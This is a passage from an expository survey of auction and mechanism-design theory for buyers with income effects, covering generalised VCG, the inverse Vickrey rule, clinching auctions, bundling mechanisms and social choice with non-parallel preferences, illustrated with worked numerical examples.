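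Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2020), in *Efficient and Strategy-Proof Multi-Unit Object Allocation with Money*, study rich domains of preferences that may have income effects and whose incremental valuations never decrease from one unit to the next. They prove that the generalised VCG mechanism is the only one on these domains that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and gives losers no subsidy.

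The mechanism works because the total willingness to pay is highest when one buyer takes everything, so the units sell like a single object. The VCG prices also keep the winner from preferring only some of the units. Suppose there are two units, and the strongest rival would pay 2 for one and 6 for both. The winner pays 6 for both, while one alone would cost 6 − 2 = 4, more than half the price of the pair. If the second unit is worth at least as much to the winner as the first, and the pair is worth buying at 6, the winner does not prefer one unit at 4. The argument uses only points on one indifference curve, so the sign of the income effect does not matter.

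### One preference that rules out every mechanism

Vickrey's original auction also works for quasilinear buyers whose values fall from one unit to the next. In a 2025 paper, Shinozaki and colleagues consider two or more buyers, two or more units, and a small domain containing every quasilinear preference whose incremental valuations stay the same or fall by less than some amount ε from one unit to the next. They show that adding just one preference with decreasing incremental valuations and either a positive or a negative income effect leaves no mechanism with the four properties, however small ε is. The same is true of any larger domain that contains these preferences.

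The second part of the theorem starts from quasilinear preferences whose incremental valuations never fall and never rise by ε or more. Adding the same kind of preference as before again leaves no mechanism with the required properties. This conflict requires both falling incremental valuations and an income effect. Mixing rising and falling valuations is not enough to cause it, since the VCG auction works for all quasilinear preferences.

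The two buyers and two units above are enough to follow the proof. Suppose some mechanism has the four properties and must handle both buyer 1 and the quasilinear buyers.

1. **Buyer 1's prices.** When buyer 2 is quasilinear, a quasilinear buyer in buyer 1's place would have to face the VCG prices, by Holmström's theorem. A strategy-proof mechanism must offer buyer 1 the same prices. If buyer 2 values each unit at v, buyer 1 can therefore buy units at v each. Buyer 1 wants both if v is below 2 and one if v is between 2 and 4. Efficiency requires that buyer 1 get the number they want, since the buyers could otherwise trade.
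2. **Buyer 2's prices.** As v rises past 2, buyer 2 goes from winning nothing to winning one unit. Buyer 2's price for the first unit must then be exactly 2, or a buyer with a value close to 2 would gain by lying. By the same argument, the second unit costs buyer 2 a further 4.
3. **The contradiction.** Now let buyer 2 value the first unit at 2.01 and the second at 1.97. Buyer 2 buys one unit. Buyer 1 gets the other and pays the VCG price of 1.97. After that payment, buyer 1 would pay 3 − 0.985 = 2.015 for buyer 2's unit, and buyer 2 would sell it for 2.01. The outcome is inefficient.

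The first two steps amount to running a VCG auction as if buyer 1 were quasilinear with values of 4 and 2. Shinozaki and colleagues call this mechanism the *inverse Vickrey rule*. It sets each unit's value to the highest price per unit at which the buyer is indifferent between buying that unit and stopping one unit short. In the first example, it would have sold both units to buyer 1 for 2.7, which is efficient. The rule fails in the third step because buyer 1 pays slightly less than 2 for the first unit, and the income effect then makes the second worth slightly more than 2.

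The failure depends on buyer 2's two values being different. Shinozaki and colleagues find that if every quasilinear buyer values all units equally, no mechanism has the four properties when the number of units is odd, but the inverse Vickrey rule has them for some added preferences when the number is even.

With quasilinear buyers, falling valuations protect the VCG auction from several of its weaknesses. The theorem shows that with income effects, falling valuations instead rule out the four properties. It does not imply that the resulting loss must be large, and in the proof's example the missed trade is worth only 0.005.

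### Normal goods when one number describes each buyer

A seller who knows more about the buyers can sometimes keep all the properties. Baisa assumes that each buyer's preference depends on one number, called the buyer's *type*, which only that buyer knows. Everyone knows how preferences depend on type. Baisa also assumes that a higher type means greater demand, that income effects are never negative, and that willingness to pay falls with each additional unit.

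Under these assumptions, Baisa proves that an efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism without subsidies exists when there are two buyers and any number of units, and when there are two units and any number of buyers.

One of Baisa's examples has two buyers and two units. A buyer of type θ has θ in cash, values the first unit at θ and the second at 0.9θ, and pays interest on any borrowing. If the interest rate is 100%, the mechanism works like a Vickrey auction in which anyone who bids θ for the first unit must bid about 0.703θ for the second. A buyer of type 10 bids 10 and 7.03, and a buyer of type 8 bids 8 and 5.62. The two highest bids are 10 and 8, so each buyer wins one unit and pays the other's losing bid. After paying 5.62, the buyer of type 10 would pay at most 6.69 for a second unit, and the buyer of type 8 would not sell for less than 8, so the two would not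 trade.

The factor of 0.703 has to be consistent with the prices it produces. Suppose the buyer of type 10 faces a rival of type 7.03, whose second bid is 4.94. The buyer of type 10 then pays 4.94 for the first unit and has 5.06 left in cash. Since the second unit is worth 9, this buyer would pay 7.03 for it by spending the remaining cash and borrowing another 1.97. The rival would pay the same amount for a first unit, so the two buyers should tie, as they do under the rule. A different factor would change the prices, and with them the willingness to pay that the factor is meant to represent.

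For two buyers and more units, Baisa describes a mechanism by its *cut-offs*, the lowest types that win one unit, two units and so on against each type of rival. The cut-offs determine the prices that make buyers report honestly. These prices determine the amounts each buyer would pay for a further unit, which in turn determine which cut-offs would be efficient. A mechanism is efficient if this calculation returns the cut-offs it started from. Baisa uses a fixed-point theorem to show that such cut-offs exist, though there may be more than one set.

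With two units and three or more buyers, one equation is enough. To win a first unit, a buyer must outbid both the second-strongest rival's willingness to pay for a first unit and the strongest rival's willingness to pay for a second. The equation calculates the strongest rival's willingness to pay for a second unit from what that rival would have to pay for the first.

Baisa does not settle the case of three or more buyers and three or more units. The cut-offs then depend on one another, and the fixed-point argument for two buyers relies on cut-offs that rise whenever a rival's type rises. Baisa proves that cut-offs cannot have this property when three or more buyers compete for two units. If buyer 3's type rises, buyer 1 may have to pay more for a first unit and so want a second one less. That second unit can then go to buyer 2, who wins more even though a rival's demand has increased.

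### Why a second private number is too much

The positive results no longer hold if buyers can also differ in how quickly their demand falls. Baisa considers two buyers and two units, where each buyer's demand is either steep or flat. If two buyers would pay the same for a first unit, the one with flat demand would pay more for a second. With strictly positive income effects, no mechanism whose total payments are never negative is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational, even if the seller may subsidise some buyers. This holds even if only one buyer's steepness is private.

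The proof concerns a buyer on the edge of winning a first unit. Efficiency requires that the price of this unit equal what the rival would pay for it as a second unit. But this amount depends on what the rival paid for their own first unit, and the rival pays more if the buyer reports flat demand. If the rival has the preference in the table at the start of this section, and a flat report raises the price of their first unit from 1.2 to 1.6, their willingness to pay for a second falls from 2.4 to 2.2. The buyer's own price would also have to fall by 0.2, so the buyer could lower it by exaggerating demand for a unit they do not expect to win.

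Neither impossibility theorem implies the other. Baisa's requires several preferences with positive income effects but no quasilinear ones, while Shinozaki and colleagues need just one preference with income effects, which may be negative, among many quasilinear ones. Together they cover most cases in which the seller does not know the shape of buyers' demand. Baisa's positive example assumes that a buyer's cash can be inferred from the buyer's value for a unit, which would rarely be true of telecom companies.

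According to Shinozaki and colleagues, Shinozaki later showed that, with two units, an efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational mechanism exists if the seller may subsidise losers. By Baisa's theorem, such a mechanism must sometimes lose money if it has to work for the buyers described above.

### Hard budgets and the clinching auction

The same manipulation appears when buyers have budgets that they cannot exceed. *Multi-unit auctions with budget limits* (Dobzinski, Lavi and Nisan, 2012) studies buyers who each have a constant value per unit. It uses Ausubel's *clinching auction*, in which buyers reduce their demand as the price per unit rises. When the others' combined demand falls below the supply, a buyer "clinches" the difference at the current price. Suppose buyer 1 values each of two units at 10 and can spend 10, while buyer 2 values each at 3 and can spend 5. Above a price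 of 2.5, buyer 2 can afford only one unit, so buyer 1 clinches one for 2.5. At 3, buyer 2 drops out and buyer 1 clinches the other. If the seller knows the budgets, this auction is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational, and with two buyers it is the only such auction that does not lose money. The impossibility for private budgets mentioned earlier, which covers auctions without lotteries, arises because a buyer could delay reporting a fall in demand. A rival would then pay more for a unit and have less left to compete for the next one.

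Knowing the budgets is not enough if values fall from one unit to the next. *On Multiple Round Sponsored Search Auctions with Budgets* (2011) proves this for as few as two identical units, and *Polyhedral Clinching Auctions and the Adwords Polytope* (2012) also gives an impossibility theorem for falling values. Randomisation can help when budgets are private, at least when values per unit are constant. *Incentive Compatible Budget Elicitation in Multi-unit Auctions* (2009) constructs a randomised mechanism that is efficient and gives buyers no reason to lie about their budgets. According to Dobzinski and colleagues, this construction is for an infinitely divisible good, and the question remains open for indivisible units.

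### How inefficient the ordinary Vickrey auction can be

A seller who cannot get every desired property in one auction may accept a small inefficiency. Baisa and Essig Aberg (2021), in *Quantifying the Inefficiency of Multi-unit Auctions for Normal Goods*, calculate how much a seller could lose by using an ordinary Vickrey auction. Each buyer submits one bid per unit, with no bid higher than the one before. With M units for sale, the M highest bids win, and a buyer who wins q units pays the sum of the others' q highest losing bids.

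With income effects, the best bid for a second unit depends on what the first will cost, which the buyer does not know in advance. But the buyer can rule out any bid for which some alternative is never worse and sometimes better. Buyer 1 from the table should bid 4 for the first unit and between 2 and 3 for the second. The best second bid is 3 if the first unit is free and 2 if both units cost the same. The generalised VCG mechanism values the second unit at 1, which is below this range.

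The width of this range depends on the strength of the income effect. Let k be the most by which willingness to pay for another unit can rise when a buyer has 1 more to spend. For quasilinear buyers k is 0, and for buyers who borrow at an interest rate r it is at most r/(1 + r). Baisa and Essig Aberg assume that income effects are never negative and that willingness to pay never rises from one unit to the next. They measure inefficiency by the gains that buyers could still make in a perfectly competitive resale market. If money is measured so that nobody would ever pay more than 1 for a unit, the largest possible loss is

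I(k) = Σ (M − j)k / (1 − jk), summed over j = 1, …, M − 1, if k < 1/M,

and M − 1 if k is larger. The formula gives these losses:

| Units for sale | k = 0.01 (about 1% interest) | k = 0.1 (about 11%) | k = 0.2 (25%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 1.27 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 9 | 9 |

No smaller bound is possible with only this information. In the worst case, a buyer bids 1 for every unit, as if the earlier units were free, and a quasilinear rival bids almost 1 for every unit. The first buyer wins every unit and pays almost M, after which the later units are worth much less to them. With two units and k = 0.2, the first buyer would then sell one unit for about 0.75, and the rival would pay almost 1 for it.

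The guarantee is useful when k is well below 1/M. For five or more units and borrowing at 25%, it allows a loss as large as the full value of all units but one. Baisa and Essig Aberg show that the bound is lower if the seller knows that buyers' only income effects come from borrowing at a limited interest rate.

Other common auctions have no such guarantee, even when k is 0. In a uniform-price auction, a buyer may bid zero for every unit after the first to keep the price down. A rival who values the units at almost nothing can then win the rest, so the largest possible loss is M − 1 regardless of income effects. In an auction where winners pay their own bids, smaller income effects do not reduce the worst-case loss either.

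The bound does not restore strategy-proofness. Buyers still have an incentive to find out what their rivals will bid, though it is weaker when k is small.

### Letting buyers choose from the menu

A seller can instead keep strategy-proofness and give up efficiency. *Beyond quasi-linear utility* (Sakurai, Saito and colleagues, 2008), a computer science paper, proposes a modified VCG auction that does this. Each buyer reports only the benefit they would get from each number of units if they paid nothing. The auction uses these reports to calculate each buyer's VCG prices as if everyone were quasilinear. Each buyer then receives the number of units that is best for them at those prices, given their actual cost of paying.

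No buyer can change their own prices, so none can gain by lying. But buyers could still together choose more units than the seller has. Sakurai and colleagues rule this out under two assumptions. Each extra 1 paid must reduce a buyer's welfare by at least 1, and a given payment must not do less harm when the buyer has more units. Buyers who borrow at interest satisfy both. They never choose more units than the VCG auction would have given them if they were quasilinear, though they may choose fewer.

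When they do choose fewer, units can remain unsold. Suppose the borrower from earlier sections, who has 4 in cash and pays 25% interest, would get a benefit of 10 from each of two units, and a quasilinear rival values each unit at 9. The rival's values set the borrower's price at 9 per unit, and the borrower's benefits set the rival's price at 10 per unit. A unit at 9 would cost the borrower 10.25 including interest, so the borrower buys nothing. The rival will not pay 10, so neither unit sells, although the borrower would pay 8.8 for one and the rival would pay 9 for each.

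Sakurai and colleagues also propose an ascending auction that can waste less because it uses buyers' actual demand at each price. As the price per unit rises, each buyer collects options to buy whatever the others no longer want, at the current price. When total demand no longer exceeds supply, each buyer exercises the option they like best. In the example, the borrower wants two units up to a price of 8, one up to 8.8 and none above that. The rival can therefore buy one unit for 8, gaining 1, or both for 8.8 each, gaining 0.4 in total. The rival buys one, and the other remains unsold.

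In the clinching auction, the rival would have bought both units, paying 8 for the first and 8.8 for the second. Sakurai and colleagues charge the higher price for each unit so that nobody can gain by bidding under several names, a particular concern in online auctions.

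## Packages of different objects

When buyers can win packages of different objects, there may be no mechanism that is efficient, strategy-proof and individually rational and gives losers no subsidy, even if only one buyer wants a second object. The seller can keep the other three properties without efficiency by sorting the objects into bundles beforehand and letting each buyer win at most one bundle. The outcome may then be inefficient because the seller may have chosen the wrong bundles.

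### Adding one buyer who wants more than one object

In 2016, Kazumura and Serizawa took the unit-demand domain, on which the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism has all four properties, and added one preference to it. They proved that no mechanism has the four properties if

- there are more buyers than objects,
- the unit-demand preferences in the domain include every classical way of ranking single objects and payments, and
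- the domain contains at least one *multi-demand* preference.

A buyer has a multi-demand preference if, for any single object and any payment, the buyer would prefer some larger package containing that object at the same payment. Examples are a buyer who wants up to five licences and a buyer who needs one pen and one notebook but has no use for a second of either.

The conflict arises even if the added preference is quasilinear and only one buyer can have it. The buyer who wants several objects therefore need not have income effects, as long as the unit-demand buyers may have them.

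The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism still works for some preferences outside the unit-demand class. Kazumura and Serizawa describe a buyer who would pay 5 for any object and cares about a second one only when better off than they would be with no object and a gift of 5. The mechanism never pays buyers, so this buyer is never well enough off to care about a second object. Nobody knows exactly how far the unit-demand domain can grow before the four properties conflict.

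The theorem does not apply to Malik and Mishra's buyers who only sort packages into acceptable and unacceptable, because their domain of preferences lacks most unit-demand preferences. It also does not cover identical objects, for which Shinozaki, Kazumura and Serizawa (2026) prove the separate impossibility described in the previous section.

### How the conflict arises

Kazumura and Serizawa illustrate their proof with three buyers and two objects. Buyer 1 is quasilinear and values A at 20, B at 18 and the pair at 40. Buyer 3 is quasilinear and would pay 9 for either object, but no more for both. Buyer 2 can use only one object and finds the outcomes in each row equally good:

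| Having nothing and | Having A and | Having B and |
|---|---|---|
| paying 0 | paying 41 | paying 12 |
| receiving 1 | paying 9 | paying 10 |
| receiving 2 | receiving 1 | paying 9 |
| receiving 3 | receiving 2 | paying 0 |

Suppose that some mechanism has the four properties.

1. **Buyer 2 must win something.** With nothing, buyer 2 would pay 41 for A. Buyer 1 would give up even both objects for 40, and buyer 3 would accept less, so leaving buyer 2 out is inefficient.
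2. **Buyer 1 can have A for 9 or B for 10.** Replace buyer 1 with someone who wants A and has almost no interest in B. All three buyers now have unit demand, so by Morimoto and Serizawa's uniqueness theorem the mechanism must charge the lowest market-clearing prices. These are 9 for each object, because buyer 3 would pay that much for either. If the replacement wants B instead, buyer 2 has to be content with A at 9, which requires a price of 10 for B. A strategy-proof mechanism must offer the real buyer 1 the same two deals.
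3. **Buyer 1 gets A for 9.** Buyer 2 wins something, so buyer 1 cannot have both objects. A at 9 brings buyer 1 a gain of 11, while B at 10 brings only 8. Buyer 2 therefore gets B, and individual rationality limits the price to 12.
4. **The outcome is inefficient.** Buyer 1 would pay another 20 for B. Buyer 2 would give it up in return for a refund and at most 3 more. If buyer 1 pays 29 for the pair and buyer 2 receives 3, the seller collects 26, compared with at most 9 + 12 = 21 before.

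Buyer 2's income effects cause the problem. It is inefficient to leave this buyer with nothing, but once the buyer has B at a low price, a small payment is enough to buy it back. This preference is extreme, since cutting the price of A from 41 to 9 is worth no more to buyer 2 than receiving 1 without an object. A seller who expects only ordinary borrowing costs could rule out such a buyer, and this proof would then not apply.

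Milder income effects also cause problems, as Malik and Mishra's example with borrowing at 25% interest showed. *When can we design efficient and strategy-proof rules in package assignment problems?* (Kazumura, 2020) finds that, in domains with enough variety in preferences over packages, the four properties can hold together only if every preference is quasilinear over the outcomes where the payment is not negative and the buyer is at least as well off as if they received and paid nothing. Income effects may appear only outside that range, where they do not affect the auction.

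### Why market-clearing prices do not help

When each buyer wants only one object, charging the lowest market-clearing prices solves the problem that made the generalised VCG mechanism fail. Tierney points out that such prices may not exist when buyers want packages. Suppose that buyer 1 would pay 5 for A and B together and nothing for either alone, while buyer 2 would pay 3 for either object and no more for both. If buyer 2 gets nothing, each object must cost at least 3, but buyer 1 will not pay 6 for the pair. If buyer 2 gets one object, the other stays unsold and must be free. Buyer 2 would then prefer the free object unless both were free, but then buyer 1 would want both. No prices clear the market, even though both buyers have quasilinear preferences.

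When market-clearing prices exist, a buyer may be able to manipulate the lowest ones. In Kazumura and Serizawa's example, buyer 2 gets A at these prices and buyer 1 gets B. The price of A must be 22, because at any lower price buyer 1, who already has B, would want A as well. The price of B is between 10 and 12, just high enough that buyer 2 does not prefer B to A at 22. Buyer 1 therefore gains between 6 and 8.

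But if buyer 1 pretended to want only A, the price of A would fall to 9 and buyer 1 would gain 11. With unit demand, winners' own reports never raise the prices they pay. Here, buyer 1's interest in a second object raises the price of A, so buyer 1 benefits from hiding that interest.

### Selling fixed bundles

Shinozaki and Serizawa (2025), in *Constrained efficiency and strategy-proofness in package assignment problems with money*, keep strategy-proofness but weaken the efficiency requirement. In their model, the seller decides which assignments of objects are *admissible*, meaning that the mechanism can produce them. For example, the seller might limit each buyer to three licences or reserve two licences for new entrants.

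*Constrained efficiency* requires that no allocation with an admissible assignment make someone better off and nobody worse off, counting the seller's revenue. These alternative allocations can include any payments. If every assignment is admissible, this is ordinary Pareto efficiency. The condition requires very little when the seller allows very few assignments. For example, a mechanism that never sells anything is constrained efficient, because its only admissible assignment is the empty one.

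In the *bundling mechanism*, the seller divides all the objects into bundles before the auction, with no more bundles than buyers. For example, five objects might become one bundle of A, B and C and another of D and E. The seller then runs the minimum-price equilibrium mechanism, treating each bundle as a single object and allowing each buyer to win at most one. Market-clearing prices for the bundles always exist, and the mechanism is strategy-proof, as it is in the unit-demand case. Buyers' preferences over other packages do not affect the outcome.

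Shinozaki and Serizawa prove that the bundling mechanisms are exactly those that are strategy-proof, individually rational and constrained efficient, treat equals equally, waste no object and never pay a subsidy. Their theorem applies to any domain that contains all *additive* preferences and in which every extra object makes a buyer strictly better off. A preference is additive if, at any given payment, willingness to pay for a package is the sum of willingness to pay for its objects. Additive preferences may have income effects, because these amounts can change with the payment. The domain may also include preferences for which objects are substitutes or complements, but not unit demand. The result still holds if equal treatment is replaced with anonymity or no envy.

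The theorem restricts the seller to a few of the possible assignments. With five objects and three buyers, there are 1,024 possible assignments, including those that leave objects unsold, but a bundling mechanism can produce at most six of them.

When buyers have quasilinear preferences, Holmström's theorem extends to any set of admissible assignments. The seller can choose the admissible assignment with the highest total value and calculate VCG payments within that set, so an auction with a cap of three licences per buyer can be strategy-proof and constrained efficient. Once the domain includes all additive preferences with income effects, however, such a cap conflicts with the six conditions, and only the limit of one bundle per buyer is compatible with them.

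### Why the bundles cannot overlap

Most of the proof shows that the packages available to a buyer never overlap. Shinozaki and Serizawa explain the idea with two buyers and two objects, A and B. Suppose buyer 1 sometimes wins A alone and sometimes wins both.

If buyer 2 is quasilinear and values each object at 1, buyer 1 must face the VCG prices of 1 for A and 2 for the pair. If buyer 2 values each object at 2, the prices are 2 and 4. Some buyers with income effects would take only A at the lower prices but the pair at the higher ones. If buyer 1 is one of them, then by no wastage buyer 2 gets B when valuing each object at 1 and nothing when valuing each at 2. The mechanism cannot then be strategy-proof, because if buyer 2 pays at most 1 for B after reporting values of 1, buyer 2 would gain by reporting those values when the true values are 2.

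The no-wastage condition determines who gets the remaining objects when there are two buyers, but not when there are more, so the proof then uses equal treatment. Equal treatment also makes the same bundles available to every buyer. If the mechanism always gave both objects to buyer 1, constrained efficiency and the other conditions would make the price zero. Buyer 1 would then gain 6 and buyer 2 would gain 0 when both valued the pair at 6, which violates equal treatment.

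The buyer in the two-person argument has a negative income effect. After paying 1 for A, this buyer would not pay 1 more for B, but after paying 2 for A, the same buyer would pay 2 more for B. This could not happen with normal goods. The theorem does not cover a seller who can rule out negative income effects, so such a seller may have other options.

The result needs all six conditions. For example, Shinozaki and Serizawa construct a mechanism for four buyers that violates constrained efficiency but satisfies the other five conditions, and even no envy. It normally sells A and B separately, but when three buyers all report one particular preference, the fourth may instead buy the pair for what one of those three would pay for it. Like the discounts in earlier sections, this offer depends on a coincidence.

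### What a partition loses

A small example shows how much depends on the choice of bundles. Three quasilinear buyers compete for three objects, A, B and C. Buyer 1 gets extra value from having A and B together. Apart from this, each buyer values a package at the sum of the values of its objects.

| | A | B | C | A and B together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 14 |
| Buyer 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 9 |
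| Buyer 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 8 |

The best assignment gives A and B to buyer 1 and C to buyer 2, for a total value of 21. The five possible partitions lead to these outcomes:

| Bundles | Outcome | Total value | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB and C | Buyer 1 gets AB for 8, buyer 2 gets C for 4 | 21 | 12 |
| AC and B | Buyer 2 gets AC for 6, buyer 3 gets B for 4 | 18 | 10 |
| A, B and C | Buyer 1 gets A, buyer 2 gets C, buyer 3 gets B, all for free | 16 | 0 |
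| ABC | Buyer 2 gets everything for 15 | 16 | 15 |
| A and BC | Buyer 2 gets A for 4, buyer 3 gets BC for 8 | 15 | 12 |

Only one partition reaches the best assignment, and it earns the seller less than ordinary VCG would. Both mechanisms give A and B to buyer 1, who pays 8 under bundling and 11 under ordinary VCG. The VCG price is higher because buyer 2 can compete for A alone and buyer 3 for B alone, whereas bundling makes each of them bid for both objects or neither.

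The right partition also depends on values the seller does not know. If A and B together were worth only 8 to buyer 1, the best assignment would give A and C to buyer 2 and B to buyer 3, for a total value of 18. A seller who had already bundled A with B could achieve only 15.

If the seller chooses the bundles after seeing the reports, buyers have a new reason to lie. Suppose the seller picks the partition with the highest total reported value and then charges the lowest market-clearing prices for those bundles. If everyone is honest, buyer 2 gets C for 4 and gains 3. If buyer 2 claims that A is worth 10 when its true value to them is 6, the reported total for the partition into AC and B rises to 22, and the seller chooses it. Buyer 2 then gets A and C for 6 and gains 7, while the true total value falls from 21 to 18.

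With quasilinear buyers, the seller could remove this temptation by calculating VCG payments over all partitions. Buyer 2 would then pay 13 for A and C, which is what they are worth to this buyer. On the larger domain, Shinozaki and Serizawa's theorem shows that no such change can keep all six conditions.

### Who chooses the partition

The theorem does not rank the possible partitions, so the choice is left to the seller, whose interest may differ from the public's. In the example, selling all three objects as one bundle raises the most revenue but reduces total value from 21 to 16. A government selling licences would therefore choose differently depending on whether it wants them to go where they are most useful or wants to raise the most revenue.

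Shinozaki and Serizawa suggest bundling objects that most buyers regard as complements and separating substitutes. This advice is practical when technology makes the complements obvious, as it may with adjacent frequencies, but less helpful when buyers disagree about which objects are complements.

Regulators already make such choices, because radio spectrum is continuous and has to be divided into licences. Shinozaki and Serizawa list the 3G auctions in Britain, the Netherlands, Italy and Denmark, and more recent auctions in Hong Kong and Poland, among those that sold fixed bundles with a limit of one per bidder. Public housing allocation also fits, since each household gets one home. Regulators used the one-bundle limit in spectrum auctions mainly to reduce the risk of collusion, and the theorem provides another justification. Two other common restrictions conflict with the six conditions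 on the theorem's domain. Reserving licences for new entrants, as Canada did in 2019 and 2021, treats bidders differently according to who they are, and a cap that lets a bidder win several bundles allows overlapping packages.

*Selling Multiple Complements with Packaging Costs* (2023) instead lets the market determine the bundles, which avoids having to guess the best partition in advance. The seller states preferences over ways of dividing the supply, buyers state their values for bundles, and an optimisation finds the division and assignment with the highest total welfare. Identical packages have the same price for everyone. But if the seller cares only about revenue and the market must handle all additive preferences with income effects, a mechanism whose bundles vary with the bids cannot satisfy all six of Shinozaki and Serizawa's conditions.

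### Package prices without an efficiency condition

Tierney reaches a related conclusion without assuming any form of efficiency. The theorem described earlier, that anonymity, continuity of welfare and incentive conditions together imply no envy, also holds for packages if the domain is suitably rich.

For packages, no envy means that each package has one price for all buyers, and that each buyer gets the package they like best at those prices, or nothing if they prefer that. The price of a package need not be the sum of prices for its objects. The outcome is therefore *conditionally efficient*, which means that as long as the packages being sold stay intact, no reassignment of them could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. The mechanism can sell different packages at different preference profiles.

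This is a weaker form of efficiency than Shinozaki and Serizawa's, because it compares only assignments of the packages sold at the current profile. In the example above, selling A to buyer 2 and the bundle BC to buyer 3 is conditionally efficient because no other assignment of these two packages yields more than 15, although dividing the objects differently would yield 21. Tierney's conditions therefore do not require the seller to fix one partition for all profiles.

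Tierney suggests using the result to guide the search for the best mechanism when full efficiency is impossible. The result narrows the search to mechanisms with package prices, but doesn't show which rules for choosing the packages would lead buyers to report their preferences truthfully.

The corresponding theorem for quasilinear buyers shows that, with packages, any mechanism that assigns objects efficiently and charges losers nothing, including VCG, sometimes lets two buyers both gain by lying together. Tierney derives this from Pápai's 2003 result that VCG payments cannot always avoid envy when buyers want packages. Suppose buyer 1 values A and B together at 10 and has no use for either alone, while buyer 2 values A at 4 and buyer 3 values B at 4. If buyers 2 and 3 are honest, both lose. If each reports 10 instead, both win and pay nothing under VCG, because neither one's presence reduces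 the total reported value that the others get. Each gains 4 without any payment between them.

### When everyone shares the outcome

Income effects can be even more damaging in public decisions. In *Social Choice with Non Quasi-linear Utilities*, Ma, Meir and Parkes (2018) study a group that must choose one alternative for everybody, such as what to build on a vacant site, and can charge its members. They look for deterministic mechanisms that are strategy-proof and individually rational, never pay anyone and can select any of the alternatives. Individually rational here means that nobody ends up worse off than if they got their least preferred alternative for free.

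The crucial distinction is whether a person's preference is *parallel*, meaning that the extra amount they would pay for one alternative over another does not depend on how much they are already paying. This has to hold only where payments are not negative and the person is at least as well off as they would be with the worst alternative for free. Within that range, a person with a parallel preference makes the same choices as someone with a quasilinear preference. Kazumura's condition for packages is closely related.

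For parallel preferences, VCG generalises easily. Let pᵢ(a) be the most that person i would pay to have alternative a instead of their worst alternative for free. The mechanism chooses the alternative with the highest value of

Σ kᵢpᵢ(a) + C(a),

where the weights kᵢ cannot be negative and C(a) is a fixed bonus for each alternative. Payments follow the VCG formula with these weights. Ma and colleagues prove that, if there are at least three alternatives and people may have any combination of willingness to pay, every mechanism with the required properties chooses in this way.

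If all participants, or all but one, could also have preferences that are not parallel, only *fixed-price dictatorships* remain, in which one person picks an alternative from a fixed price list and the others have no influence. This is true even if only one such preference is added per person. If two people are certain to have parallel preferences, a mechanism can still take both of their preferences into account and ignore everyone else's.

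The borrower from earlier sections has a preference that is not parallel. Suppose the alternatives are a park, a library and an empty site, which bring the borrower benefits of 10, 6 and 0. If the library is free, the borrower would pay up to 4 for the park instead. If the library costs 4, that price uses up the borrower's cash. Any further payment must be borrowed with interest, so the borrower would pay only up to 3.2 more for the park.

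If the only other person has quasilinear preferences and both people have equal weight, the borrower's price for each alternative is how much less the other person values it than their favourite alternative.

- If the other person values the library at 3.7 and the rest at 0, the library is free for the borrower and the park costs 3.7. The borrower chooses the park. For the other person to accept this, their own price for the library must be at least 3.7 higher than for the park.
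- If the other person values the empty site at 7.5, the library at 3.5 and the park at 0, the borrower can have the library for 4 or the park for 7.5, and chooses the library. For the other person to accept this, the library must cost them at most 3.5 more than the park.

A strategy-proof mechanism cannot base the other person's prices on that person's own report, so the same price list would have to meet both requirements, which is impossible. Ma and colleagues show that a similar conflict arises whenever two people have positive weight and one of them might have a preference that is not parallel. The only way to avoid it is to give weight to a single person.

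The result does not assume efficiency. If the group requires Pareto efficiency, only dictatorships remain possible if even one person has one such preference. Ma and colleagues also show that individual rationality and the ban on subsidies are unnecessary on a somewhat richer domain, where each person's welfare falls with payment at one of two rates, depending on the alternative. The two rates may be almost equal.

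The positive results for auctions are consistent with this because auction buyers usually care only about what they receive and pay. A buyer who wins A is indifferent about who wins B, whereas Ma and colleagues' theorem requires a domain in which people may rank all the alternatives in any way. In the example, the borrower's choice between the park and the library also determined the other person's outcome. In an auction, one buyer can choose A while another chooses B, so the mechanism only has to set prices at which no two buyers choose the same object. The minimum-price equilibrium mechanism does this for single objects and the bundling mechanism does it for bundles, and neither has a dictator. Shinozaki's buyers who care which rival wins fall between the two settings, which is why a mechanism could accommodate them only under restrictive conditions.
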